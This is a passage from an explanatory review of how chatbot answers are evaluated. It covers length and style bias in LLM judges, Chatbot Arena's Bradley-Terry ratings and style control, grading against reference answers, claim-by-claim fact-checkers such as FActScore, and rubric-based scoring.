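The model with much longer answers had the higher length-controlled win rate, but the other model did better on the questions with known answers. The suspicion is reasonable, but this is one pair of models, and the two measures could disagree for other reasons. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting a model for shorter or longer answers when the answer lengths overlap too little, so that the regression has enough variation in length.

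*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a different weakness in length-controlled win rates. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 8B to obey length limits, then varied the limits. Its length-controlled win rate still ranged from 23% to 29%, so a developer could gain several points just by finding the best length. The researchers argue that many requests have no right length. For example, a user who asks about the French Revolution might want two sentences or ten pages. They propose stating the limit in the request, so that the judge can treat a longer answer as a failure.

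### Style and accuracy after the correction

Correcting for length leaves the effects of every other feature of style in place. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, rewriting by ChatGPT nearly doubled the win rate without making the answers longer, so a length correction would not have removed any of the gain. Dubois and colleagues say that the same regression could correct for other features, such as lists, with an extra term for each. In principle that works for anything a program can count, but it is harder for a confident tone and impossible for features that nobody has thought of.

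Correcting for length also doesn't identify mistakes. A judge that misses a wrong total in a word problem will miss it just as easily in a short answer. The correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena doesn't measure accuracy either, because it compares one set of preferences with another. Dubois and colleagues called the Arena's votes a "silver standard" and conceded that internet users may focus on surface features and neglect factual accuracy.

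### Length in 2026 benchmarks

Length still affects current judges' ratings. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of LLM judges on medical questions, compared how the same judge rated different answers to the same question, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. This avoids the main problem with the unique-token correlation, which compared whole models. Doubling an answer's length still improved its rank by 1.3 places on one set of questions and by up to 3.0 places on a set of longer conversations. It also raised scores on a written list of criteria. The extra words may have included useful medical detail, so these figures are an upper limit on the bias toward length itself.

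Researchers have not settled on a single way to deal with the effect of answer length. Some still use AlpacaEval and report win rates both with and without a correction for length. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a preference-training method, reports both, so readers can see how much of a gain disappears with the correction.

Other studies choose the pairs so that length cannot help. *JudgeBench* (2024) takes both answers in each pair from the same model, and over its 350 pairs the correct answers average 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) includes pairs in which the longer answer is wrong. In the hardest ones, the right answer is only a "Final Answer" line and the wrong one is a long chain of reasoning from a strong model. A judge that favors detail will fail these pairs,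 though the same bias may go unnoticed or even help on ordinary ones.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) turns the idea into a score for judges that compare answers about images. The score is the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is better. A judge that is right 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second would score +20 points. The study also looked at answers that merely seem more informative. In the original data, the answer that seemed more informative was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy fell to just above guessing, because much of the judges' earlier accuracy had come from picking the answer that seemed more informative.

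YapBench, introduced in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), measures how much surplus text a model produces on requests for which a short answer is best. It does not use preferences, and verbosity directly lowers the score.

Some benchmarks check whether length and scores are related. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found correlations of 0.15 or less between answer length and an LLM judge's grade. GPT-5 wrote two to four times as much as the researchers' own models without earning higher grades for it. This is reassuring for technical questions of that kind, but as with Norman and colleagues' figures, a low correlation does not rule out a bias. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted long texts into four groups by length and found that judges did not consistently become less accurate as the texts grew.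 On one of the six datasets, some judges were more accurate on the longer texts.

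## Votes by users on public leaderboards

In most of the studies so far, researchers chose the requests and recruited the judges. On Chatbot Arena, a website that LMSYS opened in April 2023, a visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, continues the conversation if they like, and votes. The site then reveals the models' names. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted only votes from visitors who had not yet seen the names.

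Leaderboard users usually want an answer to their question, which makes their votes more realistic than those of crowd workers. But nobody controls the length, tone or accuracy of the answers they see, so the votes are only observational evidence. They show which answers won, but researchers have to infer why.

### From votes to ratings

The first tables used Elo ratings, as Wu and Aji did. According to the University of Michigan (2025), Chatbot Arena switched in December 2023 to the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the votes at once instead of updating the ratings after each one. It gives each chatbot a single strength $\beta$ and assumes that only the difference in strength matters:

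$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

Suppose A wins 75 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 75 of 100 against C. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a difference in strength of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, so A is 2.20 above C. The model then predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. To put strengths on the Elo scale, the leaderboard multiplies them by $400/\ln 10$ and adds a constant, so a difference of $\ln 3$ becomes 191 points.

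Ties count as half a win for each side. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) explains that the fit counts a tie as one win and one loss, and gives a decisive vote double weight. As its title suggests, removing a few votes can change the order at the top.

Rating each model by a single strength is a simplification. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that contests between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as expected from their ratings. They attribute this to voters comparing only the few details in which near-copies differ. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

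### Vicuna, Koala and Alpaca in the first tables

Vicuna led the first leaderboard table, which covered nine models, all open. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) added commercial models a week later. The last two columns of the table below show expected scores calculated from the May 22 ratings in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023). GPT-3.5 was the model behind ChatGPT.

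| Model | May 1 | May 8 | May 22 | Expected against GPT-3.5 | Expected against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | | 1274 | 1225 | 62% | |
| GPT-3.5 | | 1155 | 1143 | | 38% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1169 | 1083 | 1054 | 37% | 27% |
| Koala-13B | 1082 | 1022 | 980 | 28% | 20% |
| Alpaca-13B | 1008 | 904 | 937 | 23% | 16% |
| LLaMA-13B, untuned | 932 | 826 | 854 | 16% | 11% |

This gap is much wider than the earlier figure of "90% of ChatGPT's quality" for Vicuna suggests, but it is consistent with another figure from the same evaluation. Vicuna's better-or-equal rate was 45%, which gives a score between 22.5% and 45% if ties count as half a win. The Arena's 37% is within that range.

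LIMA was not in these tables. In its own study, it won 30.5% of the votes against GPT-4, counting each tie as half a win. That is close to Vicuna's 27% in these tables, though LIMA's base model was five times as large as Vicuna's.

The Berkeley imitation study looks more out of line. Crowd workers rated its best model better or equal about 70% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win, the model scored at least 35%, and it would score that low only if all of the 70% were ties. Koala, which most of the same researchers had helped build, scored 28% in the Arena. Koala isn't the model the study tested, but Arena users do seem to have noticed more of a difference than the crowd workers did, partly because they could ask for code, which the study had excluded.

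Alpaca and Vicuna are both tuned versions of LLaMA. In the table, Alpaca's rating is 83 points higher than untuned LLaMA's and Vicuna's is 200 points higher, so the choice of tuning data made a large difference to voters. The ratings don't show how much of that difference was due to style.

Vicuna also ranked one place above Google's PaLM 2, although PaLM 2 won 53% of their direct contests. PaLM 2 often refused to answer and did badly in languages other than English. LMSYS attributed PaLM 2's low rank partly to a flaw in the method, since casual users tend to penalize a refusal more than a subtle mistake.

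### Adding style to the rating model

In July 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o mini surprised many people by ranking near the top of the leaderboard. In *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, the newsletter Interconnects described battles in which the model had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, while its rival Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused a little too often.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tried to separate the two influences with the same kind of regression as length-controlled AlpacaEval. It adds four style terms to the Bradley-Terry model, for length in tokens and for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages:

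$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Each $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers' values for one feature, divided by the sum of those values and then rescaled. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so twenty extra tokens give 0.02 before rescaling if the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 if they have 20 and 40. The coefficients $\gamma_k$ measure how strongly each feature is associated with winning, and the strengths $\beta$ become the style-controlled ratings.

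| Terms included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Layout only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

With all four terms in the regression, an answer that is one standard deviation longer in this relative sense would win 56% of votes against an equally strong rival, equivalent to a 43-point rating advantage. The same increase in lists raises the win rate by less than one percentage point. The layout coefficients are larger when length is left out because long answers usually contain more formatting, so the coefficients then include some of the effect of length.

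The next table gives ranks before and after each correction. Models can share a rank.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Layout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models fell and the Claude models rose, as critics of the leaderboard had expected. On the harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up to share first place. Llama 3.1 405B gained one place on those prompts and none overall, though the post says it rose substantially.

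LMSYS acknowledged that the analysis can't establish cause. A model that works through a reasoning problem step by step writes more and is also more likely to be right, so correcting for length may remove some of the credit it deserves. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials.

### A version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for its Maverick model. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, that was above GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

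LMArena, as the leaderboard was then called, published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that they contained long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison quoted, LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference", and announced changes to its own policies. Meta denied a separate allegation that it had trained on test sets.

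| Version of Maverick | Rank in April 2025 | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental, no style control | 2nd | 1417 |
| Experimental, with style control | 5th | 1307 |
| Released | 32nd | |

Style control moved the experimental model down three places, but the released model ranked thirty places below it. So the four style terms probably missed much of what Meta's tuning had changed, such as tone. The tuning could also have made the answers more useful, and the two versions may have differed in other ways. The difference in rank exaggerates the gap in score, since many models had nearly the same score.

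The same month, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the regression, using a Gemini model to classify tone. With these controls, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time, but the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.03, compared with 0.24 for length. Most of that advantage therefore apparently came from other features of the answers or from the models that wrote them.

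One of LMArena's examples shows why tone is hard to isolate. A user asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The sample answer with a "negative" tone scolds the user for mentioning that Sally is a girl, then concludes that she has seven sisters, when the correct answer is one. Someone who votes against this answer could be objecting to its rudeness or its arithmetic.

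### The leaderboard in 2026

LMArena renamed itself Arena in January 2026. On November 22, its text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes on 427 models, according to Arena (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first, with a score of 1527. The released version of Maverick was 260th. Vicuna-13B was 393rd, Koala 415th and Alpaca 416th, the same order as in May 2023.

Style control has been the default since May 2025, as *RSI Arena* (2026) notes, but Arena also publishes the text ratings without it. *RSI Arena* applied the same method to two smaller sets of its own votes and estimated length coefficients of 0.17 and 0.39. Both intervals are wide and include LMSYS's 0.25.

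Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the leaderboard for models with web search dropped the default adjustment for style in August 2025 and went back to plain Bradley-Terry, because style seemed to have different effects there. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a new kind of battle, which interrupts an ordinary chat with one model. Users in these battles favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, so Arena added a term for each bias.

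### Bold text and varied vocabulary in French votes

The most detailed recent analysis of style uses votes from another arena, Compar:IA, which the French government runs. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models. They left out ties and measured only the text a user could see when voting.

The fullest model includes formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary. Varied vocabulary, measured as the share of different words within each stretch of 50, had the strongest stable association with winning. An answer one standard deviation higher on this measure had 16.8% better odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold text and 8.3% for length. Lists had no clear association of their own.

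These differences are small for a single vote, since raising the odds by 11% turns an even contest into a 53% chance of winning. But they add up for a model that formats everything heavily. The full correction moved 36 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

The vocabulary measure also improves on the unique-token counts in Wang and colleagues' study, which mixed variety with length, because it was almost unrelated to length. Varied words might reflect better prose or just more specific content.

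Length had the largest effect in LMSYS's 2024 estimates, while bold text and vocabulary are more prominent in those of Zilinskas and colleagues. The two studies measured differences between answers in different ways, so their effect sizes are not comparable, but part of the change may be that answers are now long, with a median of 691 tokens. One standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 45% among shorter answers, but by only 6% among longer ones.

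If style mostly distracts voters, removing its influence should bring the leaderboard's ranking closer to rankings based on tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against seven benchmarks that don't use votes, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

| Ranking | Correlation with the Epoch index (38 models) |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.72 |
| Corrected for formatting | 0.70 |
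| Corrected for everything measured | 0.64 |

Correcting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, although chance could explain each difference. This makes it difficult to treat a style-controlled rating as a measure of substance. Models that users prefer also use more formatting, and if stronger models tend to organize their answers better, the correction penalizes them for it. The researchers recommend publishing rankings with and without the correction, and say that only a controlled experiment could settle the question.

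### Presentation as part of what users want

LMSYS, the leaderboard's organizer, wrote that from the perspective of human preference, "it's not just what you say, but how you ..." That is a fair defense of a leaderboard for everyday chat. Millions of votes on people's own requests are better evidence of what they enjoy using than results on any set of 300 requests that a research team wrote.

The defense is weaker where the user can't tell whether an answer is right. LMSYS conceded in 2023 that ordinary visitors would struggle to judge answers to difficult questions, and that its data contained too few such questions. Since November 2025, Arena has had a separate leaderboard for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts. People who write these prompts may judge the answers better, but they still vote without an answer key.

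The voters also don't represent everyone who uses a chatbot. Arena's *FAQ* describes them as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, all of whom chose to visit. Many visitors may leave without voting. The French data contain roughly 208,000 reactions to 641,000 turns of conversation, but no user identifiers, so researchers can't tell how many people left those reactions or whether visitors who left none would have agreed with them.

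## Grading against a reference answer

In reference-guided grading, the judge decides whether a candidate answer is right by comparing it with a correct answer, or with a trusted source that contains one. Arena's voters and LIMA's judges had no such reference and had to judge which answer seemed better. A judge with a reference needs much less knowledge of the subject to notice a mistake.

Suppose a recipe for 4 people takes 300 grams of flour, and a user asks how much to use for 10. Assistant A opens with a friendly sentence, explains in numbered steps that each person needs 75 grams and that six more people need 450 grams, and ends by telling the user in bold type to use 450 grams. Assistant B writes only "750 grams". A left out the flour for the original four people, but a hurried judge may well prefer its answer because the explanation is clear and the multiplication is correct. A judge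 with the reference answer, 750 grams, can see that A is wrong just by comparing the final numbers.

Like any answer key, the reference measures only accuracy. If both assistants had reached 750, it would not help the judge choose between them.

Software can do much of the grading when answers are short. For search questions in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a program first looks for an exact match with the answer key, and a language model checks the answer only if there is none. This second check can accept correct answers that are worded differently from the key. The imitation models probably lost points on Natural Questions for such answers.

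### MT-Bench's ten math questions

In the math test described earlier, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer from LLaMA-13B or Vicuna-13B in 14 of 20 judgments. Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with two other prompts, one of which included a reference answer.

| GPT-4's instructions | Wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|
| Default comparison | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the problem first, then compare | 6 of 20 |
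| Compare both answers with a reference | 3 of 20 |

The reference was not a human answer key. GPT-4 wrote it in a separate request, without seeing the two candidates.

Part of the improvement may come from the wording. The default prompt listed depth, creativity and level of detail among its criteria, while the other two included only correctness and helpfulness. Those two prompts are easier to compare with each other, but their difference of three judgments out of 20 could be chance. The fall from 14 to 3 is too large to dismiss, even with only ten questions.

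GPT-4 could solve some of the problems it misjudged, including the total for the ten books. In another of the paper's examples, oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and the assistants were asked whether bananas cost more than apples and oranges. Both assistants incorrectly answered no. GPT-4 called their answers accurate and picked the one with the clearer explanation, although it gave the right answer when asked separately.

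The likely reason is that a language model bases each word on all the text before it. When GPT-4 solves the problem alone, that text is just the problem. When it judges, the text also includes two finished solutions, which make it more likely to repeat their conclusions. Asking GPT-4 to solve the problem first leaves those solutions in the prompt, and Zheng and colleagues found that it often repeated the candidates' exact mistakes in its own working. Writing the reference answer in a separate request avoids this.

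### When the judge doesn't know the answer

When the judge writes the reference answer, its quality is limited by what the judge knows. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) warns that a judge confident in a wrong answer will mark down correct candidates. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) reviewed the references GPT-4 wrote for 40 of MT-Bench's math and reasoning questions. Fifteen were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

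Financial professionals then wrote 160 questions with full solutions. One is about how a telephone lease affects a company's accounts for 2023. The company paid $3,000 that year, but the correct expense is $7,875, nine months' share of a two-year total of $21,000. Experts graded 1,200 answers from six models to these questions and to a corrected set from MT-Bench. Five of the six models then served as judges and had to pick the correct answer from pairs with one right and one wrong. The table shows three judges' agreement with the experts, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa).

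| Judge | Could it answer the question itself? | No reference | Its own reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

On questions GPT-4o couldn't answer, replacing its own reference answer with an expert's raised its agreement from 0.16 to 0.83, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. This is evidence that judges often choose wrongly on hard questions because they don't know the answer, which the experiments with planted errors mostly couldn't show.

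A model can write the reference answer as long as someone checks it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' agreement with the experts was 0.69 with expert references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers and 0.46 with no reference. Agreement fell to 0.21 with references that people had deliberately altered to be wrong, which was lower than when the judges saw the answer to an unrelated question (0.50).

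Judges can also ignore the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the new key. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, they changed the key from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. On science questions with random replacements like this one, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the key fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, which is about chance. The judges' errors were mostly rejections of answers that matched the new key.

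Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of LLM judges. That seems too strong, since GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Overruling an absurd reference answer may even be sensible. It does harm when the reference answer is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date, as it may be for questions about who holds a title or an office.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

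Most chatbot answers contain many statements, some true and some false, so a single verdict of right or wrong is too coarse. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split an answer $y$ into a list $A_y$ of short statements, each with one piece of information, and checked every statement against a source $C$:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

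The bracket counts as 1 if the source supports the statement and 0 if it doesn't. A biography with 20 statements, 12 of which Wikipedia supports, scores 60%. A model's FActScore is its average over the requests it doesn't decline. The formula gives every statement equal weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong profession. It also assumes that the source is consistent and that nobody could dispute whether it supports a statement.

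Freelancers checked biographies from three systems against Wikipedia, at $4 per biography. ChatGPT scored 58%. When two freelancers checked the same biography, they agreed 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the system.

Min and colleagues also automated the process and reported an error below 2 percentage points, but that figure depends on choosing the best version of the program for each system. One version came within 1.4 points of the human score for text-davinci-003 and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but was off by 9.9 for PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine. These errors are in the average score, where mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

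The automated scores measure the factual accuracy of long answers from models like those in the Berkeley imitation study, which did not include such a check. Alpaca and Vicuna scored about the same at each size, around 40% for the 7-billion-parameter versions, and well below ChatGPT. Arena voters, however, clearly preferred Vicuna to Alpaca.

The 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna averaged 46 statements per biography, and Alpaca's averaged 17. With 40% of statements true, Vicuna made about 18 true and 27 false statements per biography, and Alpaca made about 7 true and 10 false. If Vicuna's other answers were similar, voters who chose it got more than twice as much correct information as Alpaca gave, along with more than twice as many errors.

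### Newer fact-checkers

FActScore does not penalize omissions. One biography of Mary I of England in the paper is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A later tool, SAFE, therefore added a measure of how much an answer covers, and checked claims by web search instead of against Wikipedia alone. If an answer makes $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, then

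$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\Big(1, \frac{S}{K}\Big), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

where $K$ is the number of correct facts a reader is assumed to want. With $K = 20$, an answer with four claims, all supported, scores 0.33. An answer with 30 claims, 18 of them supported, scores 0.72 despite its 12 unsupported claims. The choice of $K$ is therefore also a decision about how much to reward length.

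SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 facts, according to the summary on LLM Stats' *LongFact Objects*. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76% of the time.

VeriScore, another successor, extracts only claims that someone could verify. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, had two people check 300 of its verdicts. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, while the two people agreed with each other on 78%. Where they agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. When the search finds no evidence for a true claim, VeriScore gives it the same label as a false one, so the score probably understates accuracy.

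When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for models that wrote long answers. VeriScore also counts true statements that are irrelevant to the question, and excluding them lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a broader set of factual requests.

*EAVer* (September 2026) replaces the fixed sequence of steps with a single trained model. The model groups related claims, searches for evidence only when its confidence is low, and keeps what it finds for later claims. This reduces the number of searches, but if the model's confidence in a claim is misplaced, it may never search for evidence about that claim.

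### Judges with retrieved passages

Many chatbots look up passages before they answer, and a judge can use the same passages as its reference. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The chatbot replied that its passages did not contain the answer. Because this reply was fluent and suitably cautious, a judge that saw nothing else found no fault with it in three separate runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it found that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

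Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, whose prices differed at least tenfold, on a larger set of labeled claims. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on faulty and sound items. The judges scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it, so the cheapest judge with the source did better than the most expensive one without it.

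People take reassurance about bias from an earlier study more often than they should. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 favor text they wrote themselves. Both models paraphrased human-written passages that answered real search queries, then rated the originals and the paraphrases from 1 to 5. When they were asked about general quality, both models rated the paraphrases 0.13 to 0.37 points higher. When they were asked how well a passage answered the query, GPT-3.5's preference nearly disappeared, while LLaMA-2's shrank on one set of queries but doubled on the other.

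The models then answered queries using pairs of passages and showed little preference for their own text. When one passage contained a false answer, they used the true one 67% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3.5 relied on whichever passage came first in about two thirds of cases and strongly favored passages written to fit the question.

The "not biased" in the title refers to self-preference, and the claim holds better for GPT-3.5 than for LLaMA-2. The models were choosing passages to use, not grading answers, with no indication of which passage was reliable. A judge that picks the false passage up to a third of the time still needs a verified reference.

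### Requests with several good answers

A single reference can mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues found that, for news summaries, giving the judge a correct reference summary worked no better than giving it only the candidate summary. Giving the judge the original article improved its precision, but adding the reference summary erased 82% of that gain. Two good summaries can include different details, and the judge presumably mistook some of those differences for errors. The article was the better reference because it contained everything a correct summary could include.

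Another approach treats the reference as an example of a good answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), one prompt has the judge choose the candidate that is closer to the reference in quality and content while still addressing the request. The paper reports clear improvements over earlier prompts that supplied a reference with little guidance. A second prompt has the judge choose the candidate more similar to the reference in meaning and style. This could bring back the original problem, since a wrong answer would have an advantage if its style matched the reference.

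Even questions written to have one answer can be hard to grade. Each question and its solution took about an hour to write and check, but Krumdick and colleagues still had to exclude 14% of their graded responses because the three graders reached no clear verdict.

### What a reference could have checked in LIMA's test

Grading against a reference answer works best for factual and technical questions, like those in LIMA's Stack Exchange examples. Most of Zhou and colleagues' 300 test requests were of other kinds, and for those a reference answer could have settled only part of the judgment.

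| Test request | What a reference could check | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Slipping something into a neighbor's dog's food | Drug and dose, against a veterinary source | How to respond to someone who may mean harm |
| A shakshuka recipe | Basic ingredients and cooking times | Which of many good versions is best |
| Advice about a bright six-year-old who is bored at school | Any factual claims about children's learning | Whether the advice suits this family |
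| A stand-up routine in the style of George Carlin | Very little | Whether it is funny |

The researchers could have reported accuracy separately from the votes wherever graders could check a response against a reference answer. Writing references for a third of the requests, at an hour each, would have taken about 100 hours of expert time. The same references would have worked for LIMA, its five opponents and any later model.

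## Grading against written criteria

Researchers can grade answers with a rubric, a list of what a good answer should do, and have a person or a language model score each item separately. They can use this method for qualities that can't be checked against a reference answer, such as how well a reply handles a user who may mean harm. The separate scores show why one answer beat another, which a vote for A or B does not.

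### How a rubric produces a score

Some criteria apply to any request, such as "the answer is accurate". Others apply to only one, such as "the answer tells the user to call an ambulance". The grader either marks each criterion as met or not met, or scores it on a scale, often from 1 to 5. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, uses yes-or-no criteria. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion is a statement worth a positive or negative number of points.

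A common way to get a single score is to add up the points an answer earns and divide by the most it could earn. If criterion $i$ is worth $w_i$ points, and $m_i$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

In the earlier flour example, Assistant A explained itself in friendly, tidy steps but told the user to use 450 grams, and Assistant B wrote only the correct amount, 750 grams. The next table shows their scores under two invented sets of points.

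| Criterion | Met by | Points, first version | Points, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct amount | B | 3 | 10 |
| Sets out the calculation in steps | A | 2 | 2 |
| Opens in a friendly way | A | 1 | 1 |
| Highlights the final amount | A | 1 | 1 |
| Score for A | | 57% | 29% |
| Score for B | | 43% | 71% |

The grader's marks are the same in both versions, and only the points differ. B wins whenever the correct amount is worth more than the 4 points for presentation. A 5-point penalty for an amount that ruins the recipe would have the same effect, because it would give A a negative score even in the first version.

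A rater who chooses between two responses has to weigh accuracy against presentation, but doesn't have to say how and may weigh them differently on the next request. A rubric sets the weights in advance, so others can object to them.

### Scoring accuracy and style separately

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used separate scores to evaluate models with even less alignment than LIMA. Their method, URIAL, involves no tuning. It puts general instructions and three sample exchanges, about 1,000 tokens in all, before the user's request, and the base model continues in the same manner. Two of the sample answers greet the user, give a numbered list and end by offering more help, while the third politely refuses a request for help torturing a friend.

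GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary requests, 300 of them from LIMA, from 1 to 5 on five aspects. (ChatGPT graded the safety of answers to another 200, mostly harmful, requests.)

| Model | Helpful | Clear | Factual | Deep | Engaging | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, plain examples in the prompt | 3.32 | 4.33 | 3.56 | 2.67 | 3.23 | 87 |
| Llama 2 7B, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.81 | 4.16 | 3.88 | 4.65 | 200 |
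| Llama 2 7B-Chat, fully tuned | 4.10 | 4.83 | 4.26 | 3.91 | 4.70 | 247 |
| Llama 2 70B, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.30 | 4.85 | 171 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 4.86 | 4.99 | 4.90 | 4.49 | 4.61 | 186 |

With three examples to copy, the small Llama model was as engaging as GPT-4 and nearly as clear, but it scored 0.74 points lower on factuality and 0.61 lower on depth. A judge who cared more about tone than facts would have called the two models about equal. With the same three examples, the larger base model closed two thirds of the factuality gap. A larger base model also helped in the Berkeley imitation study.

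Lin and colleagues saw their results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. They also gave tuned Llama 2 and its base model the same preceding text and compared their predictions word by word. The two models' top predictions matched 77.7% of the time, and many of the mismatches were on words of style or caution, such as "However".

People who compared pairs of answers agreed with GPT-4's scores 87.8% of the time, and they approved 94.1% of the reasons GPT-4 gave. Neither figure is strong evidence that the factuality scores in particular were accurate, because GPT-4 had no reference answers, and approving a stated reason is easier than noticing an error GPT-4 never mentioned.

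Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023) did supply reference answers in *FLASK*. They collected 1,740 questions and tasks from 122 datasets and defined twelve skills, including logical correctness, factuality, completeness and readability. GPT-4 picked the three skills that mattered most for each item, and the grader scored only those. Ten people with degrees in fields such as mathematics, economics and chemistry graded four models' answers to 200 items, and the researchers compared these scores with GPT-4's.

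| How GPT-4 graded | Correlation with people's scores |
|---|---|
| One overall score, with a reference answer | 0.67 |
| A score for each skill (the full method) | 0.73 |
| The same, without descriptions of each score | 0.70 |
| The same, without writing reasons first | 0.68 |
| The same, without the reference answer | 0.57 |

Splitting the score by skill helped a little, but removing the reference answer hurt grading far more than removing the written criteria. A criterion such as "the answer is factually correct" specifies what to check but doesn't supply the facts needed to check it.

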